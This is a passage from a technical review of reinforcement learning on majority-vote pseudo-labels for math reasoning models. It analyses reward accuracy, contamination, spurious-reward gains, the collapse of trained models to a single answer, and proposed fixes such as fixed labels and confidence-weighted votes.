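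Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training. This is possible because voting is repeated, so what the model learns from questions with correct pseudo-labels can carry over to other questions and may change the next vote on them. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so something does carry over. It could be better mathematics, or something simpler, such as a habit of reaching a final answer in the expected format.

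### Votes against true answers

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers as labels, and the accuracy curve was close to the one from votes. They treat this as the practical ceiling for the method. But MATH-500 is a favorable place to make the comparison, because most majority answers there are right. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, compared the two kinds of training on three benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B:

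| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on votes | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The gap is about 10 points on MATH-500 and 40 on AIME. The last column is an inflated target, though, because both kinds of training use the test questions, and a model trained on the true answers can memorize them. Training on majority votes is unlikely to match that on problems where the model is usually wrong.

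How much accuracy is lost by training on votes instead of true answers also depends on the model. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on votes scored only about 1.2 points lower than the same model trained on true answers, on 370 of the MATH-500 problems. For Llama-3.1-8B on AMC problems from 2023, training on true answers led to a pass@1 of 88.2%. After training on votes, at least one of 32 samples was correct on only half of the problems, so pass@1 can't have been above 50%.

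Adding more questions of the same kind would not close such a gap. Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a model trained on majority-vote preferences. The bound includes a separate term for the share of wrong labels, and adding more data does not change that term.

### "Lucky hits"

The AIME result needs an explanation because label accuracy, the share of questions with a correct pseudo-label, was only 37% (11 of 30) when training began. But reward accuracy, the share of samples that received the same reward the true answer would have given, was 92%.

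Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong pseudo-label still gives a sample the correct reward. Suppose the true answer is 204, the pseudo-label is 96, and a sampled answer is 31. The sample earns 0 because 31 does not match 96, and it would also have earned 0 against 204.

How often this happens depends on how the samples spread over the possible answers. For one question, let m be the share of samples that give the pseudo-label and c the share that give the true answer. If the pseudo-label is right, every reward is right. If it is wrong, the samples in m earn 1 and deserve 0, while the samples in c earn 0 and deserve 1. All the rest earn 0 and deserve it. On a mislabeled question, then,

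reward accuracy = 1 − m − c.

For a whole set of questions with label accuracy L, and with m and c averaged over the mislabeled ones,

reward accuracy = 1 − (1 − L) × (m + c).

Substituting 0.37 and 0.92 gives m + c of about 0.13, so on the mislabeled AIME problems, the wrong answer that won the vote and the true answer together made up only about an eighth of the samples. This is consistent with the same experiment's finding that the untrained model's most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of its answers.

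The arithmetic is correct, but the rewards can still be bad. For example, 11 of a question's 64 samples might give the wrong answer that wins the vote, while 4 give the true answer and 49 are scattered over other wrong answers. The reward is right for those 49 samples, or 77%, but all 11 positive rewards go to a wrong answer. A reward of 0 for every sample would teach the model nothing, yet it would be right for 60 of the 64, or 94%.

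If all 64 samples went into the GRPO update, the average reward would be 0.17. Each of the 11 winners would get a weight of about +2.2, and each of the other 53 would get −0.46. The four correct samples among those 53 would be pushed down as much as the 49 wrong ones. The lucky hits are accurate, but they don't distinguish the right answer from the other losing answers, and the probability they remove goes mostly to the winner.

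The 92% reward accuracy on AIME looks less impressive because the untrained model solved only 12.9% of the problems, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time. The model more likely learned mathematics from the 11 problems with a correct label, where the positive rewards were also right.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a 2026 paper on training without labels, defines label accuracy and reward accuracy in the same way, but its example of a lucky hit is mistaken. The example is a correct minority answer that earns 0, but 0 is the right reward only for minority answers that are incorrect.

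### Why the luck runs out

Lucky hits occur when answers are scattered, and training makes them less scattered. Each update makes the pseudo-label more frequent, so on a mislabeled question m grows and reward accuracy falls toward zero. Shen and colleagues give an example with 32 samples, where 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. Only those last 4 get the right reward, so reward accuracy is 12.5%. This is much lower than in the previous example, even though the correct answer is much more common.

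Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions have few options to spread across, even at the start of training. If 45% of samples choose one wrong option and 25% choose the right one, reward accuracy is 30%. This may partly explain why TTRL helped so little on GPQA, though a low share of correct labels would be enough to explain it.

Shen and colleagues audited the rewards while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH-500. Reward accuracy began at 94.67% and ended at 94.21%, so the rewards did not become more accurate as the model improved. In the last 15 updates, 82% of the reward errors were false positives, meaning wrong answers that received a reward of 1. Voting makes false positives at least half of the errors on any mislabeled question, because the pseudo-label is by definition at least as frequent as the true answer. At 82%, the winning wrong answers outnumbered the correct answers on mislabeled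 questions by more than four to one.

Yang, Xia and colleagues object to the lucky-hit account more broadly. They argue that the mechanism Zuo and colleagues count as a strength is a major cause of early stagnation, because a model can raise its reward by answering more consistently, whether or not it is correct. In their run on AIME with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of samples giving the most frequent answer rose much faster in training on majority votes than in training on true labels. Accuracy leveled off once this share reached its maximum, after about 125 steps. This is expected under GRPO, because a group of samples that all give the same answer doesn't change the model.

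We can partly predict which questions will be mislabeled. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across 64 samples per MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-3B, very common answers were generally right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers in between were unreliable, and these are also the ones GRPO can still make more or less likely.

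### Learning to finish

Part of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each of the five levels separately, with a limit of 3,072 tokens (pieces of text) per solution. These are the results for the two ends of the scale:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average length before | Average length after |
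|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 tokens | 624 tokens |
| Hardest level | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 tokens | 985 tokens |

Oddly, the untrained model was hardly better at the easiest problems than at the hardest, and its solutions to the easy ones were longer. The most likely reason is that it often failed to stop. As a rough calculation from averages, if its finished solutions to easy problems were already about 620 tokens long and all the others ran to the length limit, about 70% of its solutions to those problems would have hit the limit. That would leave about 30% finished, close to the 26% that were correct.

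Majority voting can teach a model to finish its solutions, whether or not the pseudo-label is right. A solution that never reaches an answer can't match any label, so it earns a reward of 0, and only finished solutions earn 1. The habit of finishing would also transfer easily from one benchmark to another.

It can't account for everything, because the reasoning models in the TTRL experiments also improved, and they had a limit of 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B gained 17.5 points on AIME.

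The size of the gain also depends on how the model generates its answers. In the main results, which average over random samples, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B doubled its AIME score. When Zuo and colleagues instead had the trained model always choose the most likely next token, it solved 20.0% of the problems, the same score an earlier paper had reported for the untrained model.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models with official or standardized results for the same untrained models. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were significantly too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one did when properly tested. The researchers suggest causes including poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling settings and tight length limits, all of which a developer can fix without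 training anything.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

A control experiment can separate the effect of good labels from the effect of training itself. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large separate set of problems, using a series of progressively worse rewards. The test was MATH-500, on which the model had scored 49.4% before this training.

| A solution earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
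|---|---|
| it gives the true answer | 29.1 points |
| it gives the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| it gives a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

For the third row, the researchers kept only questions where the majority answer was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that answer. Training on these wrong labels produced nearly nine tenths of the gain from ordinary majority votes. A large gain on this model and benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that the votes were accurate.

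The researchers traced much of the effect to the Qwen2.5-Math models' tendency to write Python code in their solutions, even though they cannot run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its solutions before training, and those solutions were correct far more often than the rest. Training with any of the flawed rewards raised the share to about 90% or higher. When the researchers induced the same behavior without training, by forcing every solution to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%.

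Coin tosses can favor a model's existing habits even though they reward and penalize everything equally often. In a version of the paper revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one round of updates can move the probability of a piece of text, commonly to within 20% of its old value. If a piece already has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never restrains its growth. Random pushes that should cancel out then add up in favor of whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

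Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly stayed the same or got worse under the random and wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL itself on ten models. It consistently improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. This conflicts with the results of Zuo and colleagues, who report that Llama-3.1-8B gained 15 points on MATH-500 and Llama-3.2-3B nearly 18. The two teams used different set-ups, and nobody seems to have established which difference matters.

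### Memorized test questions

Another reason to doubt results on Qwen models is that the models may have been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's rate of exact completion was 42% on the AMC problems, 20% on AIME 2024, and zero on AIME 2025 and another test, both released after the model.

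Three of the four benchmarks in the main TTRL experiments are therefore suspect for these models. Contamination affects the votes as well as the final scores. When a model has memorized a published answer, its samples will agree and be right, so label accuracy on a memorized test is weak evidence of label accuracy on new questions.

Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have memorized, using randomly generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step problems. Accurate rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers made training unstable and brought small gains at best, which faded on the longer problems. The accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers, so it also gave more information than a reward of 1 or 0.

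The same team found that much of the gain on MATH-500 came from the prompt format. The usual procedure wraps each question in a chat template, a set of markers that present it as a message in a conversation. The untrained Qwen model scored much lower with the template than without it, and training largely made up the difference.

Wu and colleagues conclude that memorization is the main explanation for gains from meaningless rewards, but others disagree. Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offers a model of how such rewards can help even without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The strings contained no problem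 to remember, so the instruction alone was enough to bring out some useful behavior. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

These results mean that a rise in a Qwen2.5 model's average score on an old benchmark is not enough to show whether the model learned anything from the votes. They don't prove that TTRL's labels are useless. Random rewards produced smaller gains than votes did, and on AIME 2025 true answers had a clear advantage over every substitute Shao and colleagues tried.

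### An audit problem by problem

An average can also hide changes on individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed each problem through training with Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and pooled the results from MATH-500 and AIME 2025. By their count, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably at the start. During training, the models learned to solve another 0.7% but got worse on 21.6%, a ratio of 31 degraded problems to each one learned. The researchers call the headline gains of TTRL "largely an illusion of learning".

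The ratio depends heavily on definitions, which the paper gives in an appendix. Lin and colleagues saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. For each problem, they compared the share of correct samples over the first three checkpoints with the share over the last five:

| Category | First three checkpoints | Last five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 70% | at least 60% |
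| Learned | below 15% | at least 50% |
| Degraded | at least 50% | more than 20 points lower |
| Marginal degraded | 15% to 70% | more than 15 points lower |
| Marginal stable | 15% to 70% | any other result |
| Always wrong | below 15% | below 50% |

The test for "learned" is much stricter than the test for "degraded". A problem that improves from 20% to 95% counts as "marginal stable", although its majority answer may well have changed from wrong to right. A problem that slips from 95% to 70% counts as "degraded", although the correct answer is still the majority answer. That problem also meets the condition for "stable always right", so the categories overlap, even though the paper describes them as mutually exclusive.

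The starting point matters even more. The comparison begins with the first three checkpoints rather than the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model solves a problem 30% of the time, reaches 80% early in training and ends at 50%. The audit counts that problem as degraded, even though the model solves it more often than it did before training. The audit also treats any problem the model learned to solve before those checkpoints as one it could already solve.

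Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of the roughly 343 degraded cases in the pool. The overall rate of 21.6% is not typical of any of the three models. Llama-3.2-3B degraded on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

### How the average can rise while problems degrade

Average accuracy rises if small improvements on many problems outweigh large losses on fewer. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, the share of correct samples rises from 75% to 100% on 45, falls from 60% to 25% on 22, and stays the same on the rest. Average accuracy goes up by about 3.6 points, although the majority answer has become wrong on many of the 22 and has not gone from wrong to right on any of the 100. Lin and colleagues attribute most of TTRL's gains to sharpening, which is training that moves probability onto answers the model already favors.

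On the stable problems, the share of correct samples fell by 4 points for Llama and 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B between the first three checkpoints and the last five. This suggests that if sharpening raised the average, it did so very early, before the audit's starting point.

The numbers for Llama on MATH-500 are still inconsistent. The degraded problems lost 63 points on average, which, given the sizes of the other categories, implies a final accuracy of at most about 31%. But the paper's main results show accuracy rising from 43.9% before TTRL to 52.1% after it. Perhaps the main results come from the best checkpoint and the audit from the end of training. Until that is clear, the audit is better evidence that a weak model can lose correct answers under TTRL than of how many it loses.

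### Correct answers that win early and then vanish

The finding most relevant to voting is that the correct answer can win most of the votes early in training and lose them later. Lin and colleagues studied the MATH-500 problems that ended up degraded or always wrong for Llama-3.2-3B. The correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems early in training and almost none in the last third. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers chose the problems by how they ended. But the starting level was high, and problems that entered the degraded category at any point rarely recovered.

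A close vote can tip in this way even though the problem's difficulty stays the same. Suppose 50% of a model's samples give one wrong answer and 45% give the right one. In a majority vote over 64 samples, the right answer wins about a third of the time, and each win makes it more probable. But the wrong answer wins about twice as often, so on average it becomes more probable. If its lead grows to 60% against 35%, the right answer wins fewer than 2% of votes, and nearly every update makes the right answer less probable. The same process can also make a right answer that starts with a small lead win nearly every vote, which is how TTRL improves a model when it works.

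Lin and colleagues call the early period, while the correct answer can still win the vote, the "correct-answer extinction window". They detect it without an answer key by tracking the flip rate, the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it had collapsed. The flip rate also fell before the drop in pass@1 became visible, so they use it to decide when to weaken or skip updates. It is useful only for timing, because the majority answer also stops changing when the vote has settled on the right answer.

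## What happens when training on majority votes continues

Zuo and colleagues ran test-time reinforcement learning on sets of 30 to 500 questions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward on as many as 17,398 problems and tested the model on different ones. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in training with true answers. On the largest set, accuracy then collapsed, and the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

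### From parity to collapse

The team mainly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used for the best-known TTRL result. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The update rule was a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The three training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder competition problems. The test score was the average pass@1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC problems.

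On MATH and the old AIME problems, training on votes reached the same peak accuracy as training on true answers, within statistical error. On these two sets and on DAPO, the peak was about double the untrained model's accuracy, although Shao and colleagues also got large gains from this model with random rewards. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at three quarters of the final level reached with true answers. It then fell steeply, while the run with true answers kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes, and when a larger and newer model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was trained on DAPO.

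At 16 problems per step, a full pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps, so accuracy peaked between a third and just over half of the way through the first pass. The model had seen each problem at most about once, so the collapse can't have come from training repeatedly reinforcing the same wrong answer to the same question. The model must have learned something that carried over from one question to the next.

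When test accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with 1, surrounded by a few random words or symbols. One question asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, and the right answer is 8. The untrained model began to work through it step by step, while the trained model wrote "espionage" and then gave 1 as its final answer.

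### Why one answer to everything earns the full reward

The reward measures only whether the samples for a question match one another. If all 32 samples end with the answer 1, the majority answer is 1 and every sample gets the full reward. A model that always answers 1, whatever the question, therefore has an average reward of 1, the highest possible. A model that answers correctly in 70% of its samples and spreads the rest over other answers averages only 0.7.

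The reward also cannot move the model out of this state, because a group of samples with equal rewards produces no update. Shafayat and colleagues included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but it did not prevent the collapse.

They suggest that on difficult problems a model can become consistent more easily than it can learn to solve them. This probably happens through questions on which the samples rarely agree. If 28 of 32 samples give 28 different answers and the other four give 1, then 1 wins the vote. Learning to write a right answer does little for the next vote, because a right answer is usually specific to its question. A default guess such as 1 can win on thousands of questions, and each win makes the model more likely to give it on the others.

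A model may still reason correctly after the collapse. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with votes among 16 samples. After 846 updates, the model correctly calculated that reaching a certain concentration of sucrose in 100 grams of water takes 0.2 moles, or 68.4 grams, but then wrote 0 as its final answer. On another problem, it correctly derived the maximum speed of a wheel as the driving torque divided by the friction constant, and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because all the other samples for each problem also ended in 0.

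The training set had 1,024 problems, so at 64 problems per update the model had gone through it about 50 times. The reward depended only on the final answer, which may be why a reviewer who read only the steps before it would have found nothing wrong.

Training on majority votes worked for only one of the models in this study, the mathematics-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose.

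### How agreement compounds

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* offers a theory of why training on votes makes a model more and more consistent. It starts from an ideal update, which maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. If the majority answer has probability p before the update, its probability afterwards is

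new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This is easier to follow in terms of odds, p / (1 − p). Each ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β is 1. An answer with a probability of 0.40 has odds of 0.67. One update raises the odds to 1.81, which is a probability of 0.64, and two more raise the probability to 0.83 and 0.93. All the other answers shrink in proportion:

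| Ideal updates | Majority answer | An answer that started at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

The arithmetic is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If the correct answer started at 30%, three updates nearly eliminate it.

A real update covers only a fraction η of the distance to the ideal one. The researchers prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and η never falls below some fixed positive value. As the probability gets close to 1, each update multiplies the remaining gap by a roughly constant factor. For ideal updates, that factor is e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 when β is 1.

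The theorem also shows that solutions with the majority answer keep their frequencies relative to one another, while all other solutions disappear. If a fifth of the solutions that reach the majority answer use bad reasoning, a fifth still will at the end, because voting on final answers doesn't favor better-reasoned solutions.

In the theory, the penalty is always measured from the latest model, so it slows the process without stopping it. A penalty measured from the original model would stop it. With β at 1, the majority answer in the example would settle at 64%. But developers use much smaller penalties, or none. With β at 0.005, the value the researchers tried, the majority answer would settle so close to 100% that the difference wouldn't matter in practice.

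### When the majority changes

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the majority answer never changes, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. The researchers tested it on four MATH-500 problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer did not change on any of the four, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

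The other experiments normally used eight samples per vote. On one of the four problems, the leading answer started at 12.7%. An answer that frequent would be missing from about a third of eight-sample votes, so another answer would have to win. Using 1,024 samples per vote removes most of this sampling error, which makes the test much easier to pass than it would be with the usual eight.

Training on many questions together can also change the majority answer to a question, because an update for one question affects the answers to others. TTRL's results imply that some majorities changed from wrong to right, and the audit by Lin and colleagues found many that changed from right to wrong. The extreme case is the model that answered 1 to everything, since training had replaced nearly every original majority answer with 1.

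Taken literally, the theorem doesn't predict a collapse. If every majority stayed the same, the model would end up giving its original majority answer to each training question, and its accuracy would equal that of the original vote. On most mathematics sets the vote is more accurate than a single sample, so accuracy would rise and then level off. Accuracy can fall far below its starting point only if the model loses majorities that were right, which the theorem assumes never happens. The theorem explains why samples come to agree, but the collapse depends on how training on one question changes the answers to others.

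### Rise and fall

The main experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. For a while, training on majority votes matched or beat training on true answers on three competition benchmarks. Then the share of samples matching the majority kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell.

The researchers tried to prevent the decline by tuning the randomness of the sampling, the penalty for drift, the number of samples per question, and the number of updates per batch of samples. They did this for majority votes and for four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

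The model collapsed sooner when more samples voted on each question. With 32 samples per question it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with four or eight samples lasted the whole pass of about 270 steps. A larger vote is more likely to select the model's most common answer, so that answer wins more consistently and takes over sooner. A developer who adds samples to get steadier labels may also shorten the useful part of training.

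Reusing old votes did more damage. When the researchers split each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. Those steps included up to 1,280 small updates, but most used votes from an earlier version of the model. A small penalty for drift delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

### Why small sets are safer

The same researchers then trained the model on random subsets of DAPO, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 updates each. The model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not on 32 or 128. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

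Every run processed the same number of questions, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Heavy repetition therefore did not cause the collapse. The researchers think a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, training on 32 problems had shifted the model's output probabilities less than half as far from the original as training on 512 had.

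Shafayat and colleagues give a simpler reason. On a small set, the model's samples soon agree on every question and the updates stop, whereas a large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, so the updates continue. When they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer for nearly every problem, but the answers differed between problems and accuracy stayed high. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that stops receiving updates also stops changing.

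This helps explain why TTRL looked stable. Its AIME and AMC sets have 30 and 83 problems. MATH-500 is close to the size at which the small model collapsed, but ten passes through it at 32 questions per update take only about 160 updates, far fewer than 600.

A model can avoid collapse even when its training labels are wrong. As an extreme test, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was initially wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. After 100 updates, none of the pseudo-labels was correct. The model had become almost unanimous on these wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and the AMC problems rose slightly. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to preserve a model's general ability, but the training did not produce correct answers to the 32 problems, which is the usual purpose of training on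 test questions.

The limit of 128 problems is also specific to this model and data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed stable on 12,000 MATH problems for up to two passes. The difficulty of the problems evidently matters as well as their number.

### How sharpening can help on unseen problems

Sharpening could explain how training on wrong answers improves scores on other problems, if its effect generalizes beyond the questions in the training set.

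Suppose that on an unseen problem the right answer has 40% of the samples and six wrong answers have 10% each. A simple way to model sharpening is to square these shares and rescale them to add up to 100%, which raises the right answer's share to 73%. On another problem, one wrong answer has 50%, the right answer has 30% and two other wrong answers have 10% each. The same operation lowers the right answer's share from 30% to 25%. If the first kind of problem is common enough in a test, average accuracy goes up whether or not the training labels were correct. Learning to finish a solution in the expected format could have a similar effect.

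The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. To see whether the model's preferred answer had changed, they had it choose the most likely next token at every step. The answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more likely to give the answer it already preferred.

These runs used the average log-probability of a solution's tokens as the reward instead of a majority vote, so a solution scored well if the model gave its tokens high probability, even if no other sample agreed with it. The result supports the general idea of sharpening, but it does not measure how often a majority vote changes an answer.

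In a follow-up, the researchers trained on six problems where the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong, again one at a time. They tested each resulting model on two other problems, and the answers to both went from wrong to right. But the same two problems had also been corrected in the earlier experiment. The model's most confident solutions to them were already mostly correct, so sharpening was most likely to help with them. The experiment shows that the effect can carry over to other problems, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

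### Collapse as a test of the model

The number of steps a model can train on majority votes before it collapses may indicate how much it would gain from ordinary training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* defines the collapse step as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then nearly all samples agree on a wrong answer, so nearly every reward is wrong. The researchers measured the collapse step for seven models and compared it with each model's gain from one pass through DAPO with true answers. They also measured a common alternative indicator, the gap between a model's pass@1 and its pass@256, the share of problems that at least one of 256 samples gets right.

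| Model | Collapse step | Gain on AIME 2024 with true answers | Gap between pass@256 and pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Ranking the models by collapse step gives the same order as ranking them by gain, apart from one tie. The alternative measure ranks Qwen2.5-7B first, although that model gained less than half as much as Qwen3-8B-Base. The collapse test also needed 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with true answers.

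The sample is only seven models, and five of them come from the Qwen family, so much of the pattern could reflect the difference between Qwen and the other two. Size alone is a poor guide to stability, since Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B but not as long as Qwen3-8B. The paper also says the test needs no true answers, but calculating reward accuracy requires them. A developer without them would have to watch for something else, such as a sudden rise to near-unanimous votes.

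### Stopping in time

The easiest fix is to stop training before accuracy collapses. In the DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so Shafayat and colleagues could find a good stopping point by holding out only 1% of the training problems, about 170, with their true answers. Stopping early preserves most of the gain, but it requires those answers and does not correct any votes.

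Lin and colleagues use the flip rate to time their updates, which doesn't require an answer key but also doesn't correct any votes.

### Fixed labels

Another fix is to take the votes once, from the untrained model, and keep those labels throughout training. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training on DAPO much more stable, with about the same accuracy as updated votes had reached. Fixed labels help because a model that answers 1 to a question labeled 8 gets no reward, even if all its samples agree.

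Fixed labels keep both kinds of vote error. A label stays wrong if the untrained model's population majority is wrong, or if an unlucky set of samples produced the wrong majority. A developer can reduce the second kind of error with a large vote, which takes less compute here because it happens only once. Fixed labels also rule out the improvement that TTRL gets when a later vote corrects an earlier one.

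Models can tolerate many wrong labels if those labels stay fixed. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers in a training set with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models, and a Qwen model trained on unfamiliar puzzles about graphs, got worse when half or more of the labels were wrong. On science, Qwen models coped with mostly wrong labels that stayed fixed, but all except the mathematics-specialized one failed with majority votes that changed with the model. Changing the labels as the model changes seems to do more harm than using wrong labels.

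Accuracy can still collapse when the labels are kept constant if the sampled solutions are kept constant too. In one test for *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the researchers sampled solutions to 1,024 problems once, then made 1,024 updates from those solutions and their votes. Agreement with the labels reached 100%, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. Shafayat's team instead had the model write new solutions throughout training.

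### Easier questions

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems of a kind developers usually discard. They selected these problems either by how often the untrained model was right or by its vote share, which requires no answer key. Either way, the model did not collapse in three passes, and its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. Qwen3-14B-Base did not collapse on the same problems either.

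Choosing questions by vote share removes many questions where a default guess could win with only a few votes. It also limits how much the model can change. The average reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little disagreement to train on, and the team thinks longer training could still cause a collapse. A wrong answer with a large vote share passes this filter, so the method is safest where the model's confident answers are mostly right.

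### Weighted votes

Other repairs change how the votes are counted. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SCOPE, a method that gives more weight to solutions that the model wrote with more confidence. SCOPE aims to recover correct answers that are in the minority.

SCOPE measures confidence at each token from the probabilities P of the k most likely next tokens:

confidence = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₖ) / k.

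Confidence is high when one token dominates, because the logarithms of the other probabilities are then large negative numbers. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. SCOPE averages these values within each step of a solution, then across the steps, and adds up the averages of all solutions that reach the same final answer. In the paper's example, a wrong answer has three votes out of eight and the right one has two. The right answer wins if its two solutions have, on average, more than 1.5 times the confidence of those three.

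SCOPE also divides the samples into subgroups and gives each its own pseudo-label by a vote among samples drawn at random from the whole pool. If a wrong answer leads by 34 samples to 30, and each of these votes also uses 64 draws, the other answer becomes the label for about three subgroups in ten. If the lead is 44 to 20, this almost never happens. When the vote is close, training therefore takes longer to settle on one answer, whether the leading answer is wrong or right.

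Qwen3-8B averaged 58.2% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks after TTRL and 62.2% after SCOPE. On AIME 2024, it scored 47.1% after TTRL and 52.7% after SCOPE. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.8 points higher after SCOPE than after TTRL, but scored 1.3 points lower on MATH-500.

In principle, weighting votes by confidence can correct a wrong population majority, which more samples can't do. This works only if right answers get higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. Neither *When Self-Consistency Backfires* nor Althoubi found a confidence measure that clearly improved on a plain vote. Both tested fixed models, so their results don't refute SCOPE, but they suggest that some of its gain may come from the subgroups.

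### Penalties and discarded samples

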